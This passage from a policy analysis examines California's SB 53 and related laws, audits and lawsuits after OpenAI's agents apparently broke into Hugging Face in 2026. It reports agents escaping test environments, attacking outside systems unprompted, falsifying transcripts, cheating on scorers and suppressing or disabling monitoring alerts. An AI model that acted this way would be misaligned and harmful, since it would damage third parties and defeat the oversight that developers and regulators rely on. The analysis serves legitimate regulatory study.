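At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That defense is sound for ordinary cybersecurity. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, Cal OES has no reason to want a report, because it would learn nothing about the company's models. But OpenAI's own models attacked another company without instructions to do so, which is close to the loss of control that the legislature had in mind when it passed the law. A reporting rule could cover incidents like that without covering every stolen password.

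Snow gave Cal OES's view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, when the evidence of falsified transcripts was not yet public. The office still defended the law's limits in September. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, was more critical. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said. She also called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If so, legislators knew they were writing a rule for events more dangerous than any that had yet happened.

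Her doubt about compliance is fair, but it is not evidence that anyone broke the law. A developer with no qualifying incident complies by filing nothing, so an official who receives no report can't tell whether the developer had no incident or hid one. The more narrowly the law defines an incident, the less the official can infer from the lack of a report.

### How other breakouts became known

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. One day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI had disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment and posted to the software platform GitHub.

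In each of these cases, the public learned what had happened because the company disclosed or confirmed it. The public learned of another case from Reuters, which in early September tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident where autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta.

Relying on companies to volunteer reports would be unwise, even though the run of disclosures suggests that they will sometimes report embarrassing events without a legal duty. Several of the announcements followed a public attack on Hugging Face that somebody was bound to trace eventually, and the German case stayed hidden for months. KQED asked how often frontier models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. California requires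 a hacked company to disclose a data breach but has no matching rule for the company whose model did the hacking.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the intrusion?

Senator Scott Wiener argues that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because the bill had "multiple state pathways" for triggering it. In July, he had told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished.

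Wiener has a good case on incident reporting. The final text of SB 1047 covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted autonomously without a user's request or when the developer's controls suffered a critical failure. Both descriptions fit the intrusion well. An official would not have had to decide whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving a developer, or what a particular test was designed to elicit.

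But the official would still have had to decide whether the event increased the risk of a disaster, which is also the most disputed element under SB 53. SB 1047 would have removed two of the three obstacles and left a version of the third, so Wiener's claim is probably right, but not certain. Even if a report had been required, it might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing until the attack was over.

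### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

OpenAI wanted a narrow definition of a serious incident. According to The Next Web, it wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would easily meet that definition. The agents' messages to one another and their takeover of OpenAI's own systems might not, because they involved no third party's secrets. Yet OpenAI or a state office could have recognized those events as warnings of the attack.

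The request also concerns monitoring more than reporting. A developer could monitor every training run and still have nothing to report unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. But because the duty to report begins when a company "discovers" an incident, the company has a reason not to look very hard. A duty to monitor would fix this weakness by requiring it to look.

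Several people doubted OpenAI's motives. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Calvin found its account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", although he welcomed the proposal and thought it useful for OpenAI to acknowledge that a model can be dangerous before release. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, said the expense of regulation could give established companies a commercial "moat". OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation.

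The suspicion is reasonable for the monitoring duty. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a significant amount of computing power. Those burdens would be harder on a competitor with less money. But the suspicion is a poor objection to wider reporting, because a report with four short items would cost almost nothing for a company that can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations. Kimura himself accepted that OpenAI could benefit from the rules and that the public might need them anyway.

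OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. On 27 October, at another oversight hearing on SB 53, lawmakers were still promising new bills for the next session. Bauer-Kahan said the package would be "comprehensive in its protection of our communities" (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Newsom had meanwhile ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on AI safety.

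### Near misses and the cost of over-reporting

Legislators could widen the law to include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Before the intrusion, the California Report of 2025 recommended tracking near misses as well as actual failures, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The legislature instead limited some categories to incidents that cause injury. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

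Arnold and Llerena would make developers report the incidents most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. They suggest three signs of such an incident: it is unexpected, it indicates advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or it exposes a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an incident could require one without involving either.

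This would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the unauthorized internet access in May. The drawback is the number of reports it could generate, because models often misbehave in small ways. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and in OpenAI's July tests alone, about 1,200 agents joined an unauthorized exchange of messages. If every attempt to deceive a scorer required its own report, Cal OES would receive thousands of trivial filings and might overlook a serious one. Engineers would also spend time on paperwork during an emergency.

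Ziosi (2026) accepts in *Trust but Verify* that California must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents and must decide how to triage the reports. Vague reporting triggers make both tasks harder. The term "unexpected" has some of the same problems as "deceptive", since a company could claim that it had expected its agents to misbehave.

A trigger based on plain facts would work better. The law could require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorized access to an outsider's computer system, or gets online from an environment meant to block internet access. An engineer can usually establish either fact without deciding what the model intended or how much the risk of catastrophe has grown. The known breakouts of 2026 would have produced a manageable number of reports if a developer could report related actions by many agents as one incident. This rule would miss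 some worrying behavior that stays inside a test environment, but the quarterly summaries of internal use could cover it.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest sensible ways to limit the burden of reporting. A developer could send a short notice first and a full account once the event is under control, or sooner if officials ask. Only the most severe incidents would need an immediate response from the police or other authorities. California already gives companies 15 days to write a few sentences, so it could ask for a notice within three days and a full explanation a month later without adding much work.

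## What the state offices do with the reports, and whether they can check them

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES, hosts the portal through which developers file their reports under SB 53. Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

### Who else in government can see a filing

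SB 53's reporting section, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES or the Attorney General pass incident reports and protected reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They do not need the developer's permission, but they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

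Other developers are not on the list of recipients, although a weakness that lets one company's agents escape may well exist at another. Cal OES could still issue a general warning in its own words.

The rules are tighter for internal-use summaries. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The section does not require anyone to review them or list them among the documents that officials may pass on. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could evade its developer's monitoring, the analyst who read it would have no express authority to send it to the governor or a federal agency. Cal OES might argue that those officials had a need to know, but legislators listed the other two kinds of document and could easily have listed this one. This is strange because the summaries are the state's only regular source of information about unreleased models.

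All of these filings are exempt from California's public records law. Secrecy makes sense for a report that describes a way around a safeguard, since the method might still work. But it also prevents outside researchers from spotting errors, so the office that receives the report has to check it.

New York's DFS office has discretion to pass incident reports to other government bodies, including the state's Attorney General, according to DWT.

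Both states can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least about as strict. In New York, a developer that chose the federal rule would still have to give the DFS office copies of its federal incident reports. California's law has no such condition, so Cal OES could approve a federal rule and then stop receiving reports from the developers that followed it. Cal OES controls whether this happens, because it decides which federal rules qualify and must withdraw its approval if a rule no longer meets the state's conditions.

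### What the yearly reports will contain

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymize and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity will be hard to keep with so few companies. If Cal OES described an incident in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's servers, informed readers would know which developer it meant. The office may have to remove the technical details that would make the report useful.

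California's official account of 2026 may have little to describe and could omit the year's best-known AI incidents. Cal OES has already decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, and Mission Local reported that the law did not cover the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta either.

New York's first report is due a year later and covers more. Besides incidents, it must include anything else the DFS office considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any changes to the act that the office recommends. So even in a year when no developer reported an incident, the office could write about near misses or complain about uninformative summaries.

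### Why an emergency agency and a financial regulator

Senator Wiener's July 2025 draft would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but the final law sends them to Cal OES, which coordinates California's disaster response. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the aim was to have severe events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

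Sending the reports to Cal OES makes sense for the worst incidents. If a model disabled a hospital network, the office would already know whom to call. A company may also be more candid with an emergency office than with the state's top prosecutor.

Experience with wildfires and earthquakes is little help with most filings, though. An official who reads a summary of internal use has to judge whether the developer's tests were well designed and whether its conclusions follow from them. DWT also notes that SB 53 does not give Cal OES broad rulemaking power, so the office cannot respond to vague filings by writing stricter rules.

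New York chose a department that supervises banks and insurers. DWT notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade, and may seek the same role in AI. Its supervisors are used to checking whether a company follows its own written controls, which is also the main question about a developer's safety framework. But bank accounting rules took decades to settle, and no comparable rules exist for measuring whether a model might deceive its developer.

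No budget or staff total for either office's AI work is publicly available. The DFS office, which the large developers will fund, hired its first full-time employee, a lawyer with a background in compliance, only in September 2026. Cal OES has at least one specialist in AI policy, Michael Chen. He joined the agency after working at the University of Oxford on a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, according to a disclosure in the study (Ziosi et al.).

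The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cited "the limited resources and expertise of state government" as a reason to make sure that qualified independent auditors were available.

### What officials cannot check

Even a well-staffed office would face a more basic problem, because neither law gives the state access to the models. Suppose a developer reports that an agent escaped from a test environment through a faulty network setting, which engineers have now corrected. An official can compare the dates in the report with the company's public statements. To find out whether the correction works, someone has to put the same model into the repaired environment and let it try to escape many times. If it escaped in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of seeing no escape in 300 independent attempts would be:

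0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

Three hundred attempts without an escape would be fairly good evidence that the true escape rate was below 1 percent. Even a rate that low might be too high for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July. With 10,000 agents, a rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 50 escapes. An official can't estimate the rate from a report that just describes the fault as "fixed".

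Officials without access to the model can only compare one account with another, which sometimes works. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, so an official could have checked the two companies' statements against each other. METR could check Anthropic's public risk report against a private version. Cal OES usually has neither a victim's account nor the full assessment to compare with an internal-use summary.

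The reports can still alert officials to a danger in time to act, and a developer breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk in one. But an official who has only the text will struggle to tell a careful report from a careless one, especially when both conclude that the risk is low.

California may eventually have computers for testing models. Legislators intended CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in SB 53, to support safety testing as well as research. The Government Operations Agency must send legislators a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists the deadline but no completed plan. To run a company's closed model on the cluster, however, the state would need the model's weights, which the developer could refuse to hand over.

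### The Carnegie study

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a study of how to implement SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. Singer and the other writers argue that a government that regulates AI before it has enough evidence may commit itself to rules that do not work, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence for better rules later.

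The paper lists several decisions that will shape California's approach for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. Cal OES can decide only the last of these on its own. The legislature set the computing and revenue thresholds for coverage in the statute, and developers choose how detailed their frameworks are, as long as they cover the ten required subjects.

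SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but does not specify in what order or how quickly. The office should not rank them by the damage already done, because a harmless escape is more urgent than a damaging incident that is over if the escaped model is still running and other developers probably share the weakness it used.

For the longer term, the authors want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI, make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. They call SB 53 a critical first step, think more regulation of advanced AI should follow, and expect California's experience to help other governments, including the federal one.

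The paper also says that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. That description is too generous to SB 53, which provides hardly any means of verification. The paper's call for stronger evaluation suggests that its authors recognize this.

Several people who worked on the study have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Besides Chen, they include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the earlier California Report and is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study and is now at OpenAI. These moves were disclosed and do not discredit the study, but they illustrate a hiring problem for the states. Few people understand both frontier models and public policy, and the companies that need supervision are recruiting them too.

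### SB 813 and AB 1405

California has begun to create a profession of outside auditors who could check the reports. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Both concern audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which would presumably include audits of whether a developer follows its framework under SB 53.

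SB 813 creates a class of auditor, the independent verification organization, with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for these organizations by 1 January 2028. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. A verification organization may charge a developer the market rate for an assessment, but the payment may not depend on the result.

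SB 813's framework for third-party AI auditors is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says. The law expressly does not require a developer to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit. Its new duties fall on auditors and the agency, not on developers, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements".

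The state might learn little even if a developer ordered an audit. SB 813 requires each verification organization to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but the report does not have to include findings about any company or model.

A developer might volunteer for an audit to strengthen its position in court. If someone sues it over harm from its model, an audit that followed an approved standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Under the 2025 version of the bill, a company with a certified model would instead have been presumed not liable unless the person suing proved otherwise, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

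AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. The auditor gives its report to the company it has audited. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

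Legislators weakened one of the bill's protections before passing it. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The longer ban was better, because an auditor who hopes to join a developer soon after the audit has a reason to go easy on it.

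The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's argument that California would be setting up its own system while national and international standards were still developing. A year earlier, the group had objected to compulsory audits because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and rules for auditors' conduct. A state that accepted both objections could not require audits or prepare for them. The preference for international standards is still reasonable, and SB 813 requires the agency to align with existing ones where practicable.

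CalChamber had a better objection to an earlier draft of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI in every field (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). CalChamber doubted that any seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

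OpenAI supported both bills. The bills' deadlines for the criteria and the registry fall two and three years after SB 53 took effect, so there will not be a working system for some time. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to move faster on both.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the full audit report, and the company must publish a summary.

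An audit like this should catch a developer that never did the assessments it promised, but it is less likely to catch one whose assessments were badly designed, because the auditor mainly checks compliance.

Anthropic proposed a more thorough review in June 2026. Developers would have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks, including whether the developer's redactions were justified. METR's reviews of Anthropic are similar, but they will continue only as long as Anthropic invites them.

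### The November 2026 recommendations

After the summer's breakouts, Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draw up stronger rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, including the idea of a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

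The recommendations would change the basis of California's system. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.
- Independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident.
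- They would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The governor's office justified the proposals partly by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. No one is publicly known to have reported any of them to Cal OES under SB 53.

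None of these recommendations is law. The table separates them from the measures that states have enacted.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must a developer accept outside checking? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | No |
| California's SB 813 | Enacted, criteria for verification organizations due by 1 January 2028 | No |
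| California's AB 1405 | Enacted, registry of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, in force from 2027 | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance by large developers |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed | Yes, testing throughout a model's development and use |

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to act before then by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report as "tightly focused on the most important things". The governor's office collected these reactions from supporters, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition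 the proposals will face.

One likely objection is that standards set by the state will go out of date, which is why the American Enterprise Institute prefers to start with compulsory transparency. An agency can revise a standard more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, but only if it has technical staff who notice when the standard has stopped working. The proposal to cover every AI developer would address Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. It would also cover many of the small firms that legislators deliberately left out of SB 53.

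The shutdown power would apply to systems that officials "deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Officials who rely on the developer's own account might act too late, or cut off a safe model that hospitals and businesses depend on. California's own agencies use Anthropic's Claude. An order to a developer also could not recall model weights that the public had already downloaded. These problems are reasons to give officials independent test results before they need the power, and to define in advance what counts as an emergency. They are weaker reasons to have no such power, since a company with an escaped model may be slow to admit that it has lost control.

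A cap on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest of the proposals to enforce. Bullock described the report as including a ban, while the governor's summary mentions only a power to set limits. Either would require a way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR's estimate for Anthropic was very uncertain even though METR had access to the company's internal data, and a state agency could not fairly enforce a numerical limit using such an uncertain estimate. The agency could more easily require developers to disclose how much of their research they have automated, which the recommendations also call for.

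## Enforcing the duties

Cal OES can review incident reports and pass them on, but it cannot fine a company for filing a false or late one. Only the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, can go to court for a penalty.

### Who can act on a breach

A large frontier developer in California risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report an incident, according to the National Law Review. It also risks one if it breaks its own framework. The court sets the amount based on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the Attorney General can bring these cases.

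| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can seek penalties in court | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| What the office receiving the reports can fine | Nothing | A missing or false disclosure statement, at $1,000 a day |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Only by employees who suffer retaliation | None |

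New York's list of violations is much the same, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the DFS office finds that a developer has hidden an incident, it must persuade the Attorney General to sue. The office can pass on its evidence, and the Attorney General has set up an AI unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes reported.

Neither law lets an injured outsider sue over a missing report. A company in Hugging Face's position could still sue the developer for the damage under ordinary law, but the developer's failure to warn the state would not give the company a claim under SB 53. California does let whistleblowers sue, as the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes.

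Whistleblowers may also be the Attorney General's best source of cases. Covered employees can report directly to the office, and California already requires the office to run a hotline for reports of lawbreaking. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must keep a caller's name confidential during its initial review. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must also send legislators a yearly, anonymized report on what covered employees have reported.

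### What $1 million means to a developer

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes:

$17,000,000,000 / 132,480 ≈ $128,300 per minute

$1,000,000 / $128,300 ≈ 7.8 minutes

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is about 23 minutes. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with annual revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 17 and a half hours of revenue.

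It is more useful to compare the penalty with what a company might gain by breaking the law. Suppose a safeguard promised in a developer's framework would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise revenue by 5 percent. At Anthropic's rate of about $1.29 billion a week, the delay would cost:

0.05 × $1,290,000,000 ≈ $65 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the safeguard even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53 would not have changed that.

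The total could be higher if the state proved several violations. A developer that skipped the safeguard, claimed to have used it and then hid a resulting incident would have broken three duties and could owe $3 million. SB 53 does not specify whether a failure that lasts for a month counts as one violation or as a new one each day. With daily counting, the penalty would match the gain in the example after 65 days, but the Attorney General would have to win that argument in court.

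### Other costs of breaking the law

Bad publicity can hurt a developer sooner than a penalty can. Steptoe lists the loss of public goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026, OpenAI responded with a public defense within days but conceded nothing.

Business customers have more leverage than most readers of a framework, because they can ask for contractual promises or choose another supplier. A bank that connects an AI agent to its internal systems has good reason to ask whether the developer's other agents have escaped. But California keeps incident reports confidential, so a developer could report an incident properly without its customers finding out.

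A company that plans to sell shares to the public must tell investors more, because it has to disclose its material risks. Buyers can sue for far more than $1 million over serious falsehoods in its registration statement. In its amended statement of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings are general and do not identify specific incidents for state officials, such as a particular model's recent escape. They also protect the company, since investors can hardly complain later that it hid the danger.

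The warning appears in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The fund and three other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco that month. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and asked for a court order rather than damages. The complaint cites incidents beyond Hugging Face, including an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

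The nonprofits have therefore found a way to sue without a private right of action under SB 53. This route is difficult because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that the practice cost them money or property. If the case survives, the companies may have to go through discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A developer may fear discovery more than the penalty because it would no longer decide alone what its opponent sees, though a judge can keep trade secrets sealed.

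### The investigation and the 2025 agreement

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico. He was also watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, all of which are older and broader than SB 53.

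Bonta already had a formal relationship with OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and his office supervises charitable assets in California, so OpenAI had to satisfy the office when it restructured its for-profit business in 2025. Bonta and other officials cleared the change, and in return OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

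The agreement gave Bonta an interest in OpenAI's internal safety reviews before SB 53 took effect. It also gives investigators reason to ask whether the committee had reviewed the unreleased research model that took part in the attack. The agreement required a particular safeguard, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide how to govern itself as long as it describes the arrangement.

But the state obtained those commitments only because OpenAI wanted to restructure. Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models also broke into outside systems, are not parties to the agreement. Bonta went to court under general state laws, not for breach of the agreement.

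### The subpoena

Around 1 October, Bonta announced that his office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena demanding information about the security of its models and the risks they posed. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) quotes Bonta as saying that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models do not carry out cyberattacks, both during testing and after release.

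On 30 September OpenAI said that it had notified 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models. It sent notices when a model had got past someone's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. None of the notices is publicly known to have been sent because SB 53 required it.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states that also pressed OpenAI about the intrusion. Only three states have frontier disclosure laws, so most of the coalition had to rely on whatever general powers they already had.

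### The lawsuit

On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, its for-profit company, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is brought under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. It does not list SB 53 as a legal basis for the suit.

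The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The state calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's press release on the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

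Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

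Pusateri is right that the problem is common, and the nonprofits' suit against five developers supports his claim. How common it is gives the state a reason to look at the other companies too, but does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's precautions were worse than it had told the public.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. Both allegations closely resemble breaches of SB 53, and Bonta could have tried to bring them under the new law.

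The older laws offer the state more. SB 53 provides for a penalty but not for a court order to change how a company tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law has a much lower maximum penalty, $2,500 per violation, but courts have often counted a separate violation for each person misled. If a court counted 400,000 people, the maximum would be:

400,000 × $2,500 = $1 billion

A judge would be unlikely to award anything close to that, but the calculation shows why a prosecutor might prefer the older law even though SB 53's penalty looks 400 times larger.

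The older laws are also easier to apply to this intrusion. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's broken promises or misleading statements to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could defend its statements as reasonable and made in good faith. A claim that OpenAI had failed to report the intrusion would also be difficult because Cal OES had already said the event fell below the reporting threshold.

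SB 53 may still help the state indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 as part of its case, though any penalty would be under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53. The state also has a written record of OpenAI's promises from two months before the attack, in the company's Frontier Governance Framework. As of early December 2026, no state official is publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53, and no court is known to have imposed one. New York cannot seek penalties under its own act until 2027.

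### What the investigation found out

The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office obtained that admission during an investigation that relied on subpoenas, then made it public by suing. If OpenAI had sent the same figure to Cal OES under SB 53, the filing would have been exempt from public records requests.

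The total of "more than 80" is of limited use without details, because it could include both agents that briefly reached a forbidden website and agents that took over a server. The state says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The company allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports this as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation. OpenAI says it has cooperated, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute. Companies often resist broad subpoenas, but if the state's description is accurate, OpenAI gave the state much less information than it gave the investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

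Discovery could also show what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which those investigators did not examine. The existing accounts do not quite match. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack, but in its August account OpenAI credits its own monitoring. Internal messages and sworn testimony would show which account is more accurate and help establish when a reporting deadline would have started.

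So far, older powers have produced more in this case than SB 53 has, at least in public. Cal OES may have received confidential summaries of internal use that mention some of the 80 incidents, so Bonta's lawyers may have been demanding information that another state office already had.

An official has to suspect something before subpoenaing documents about it, a weakness that a reporting duty is meant to avoid. Bonta knew what to ask because Hugging Face had caught the intruders and said so publicly. If the agents had attacked a company that never noticed, there might have been no investigation and no count of the other incidents.

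Another event mentioned in the lawsuit may be a better test of SB 53. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Interfering with alerts is also much closer to deceiving a developer's monitoring than fooling an automated scorer is. The state would still have to show that the interference demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI had to report it to Cal OES, but the public cannot find out whether the company did so.

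## How federal preemption could close the state channels

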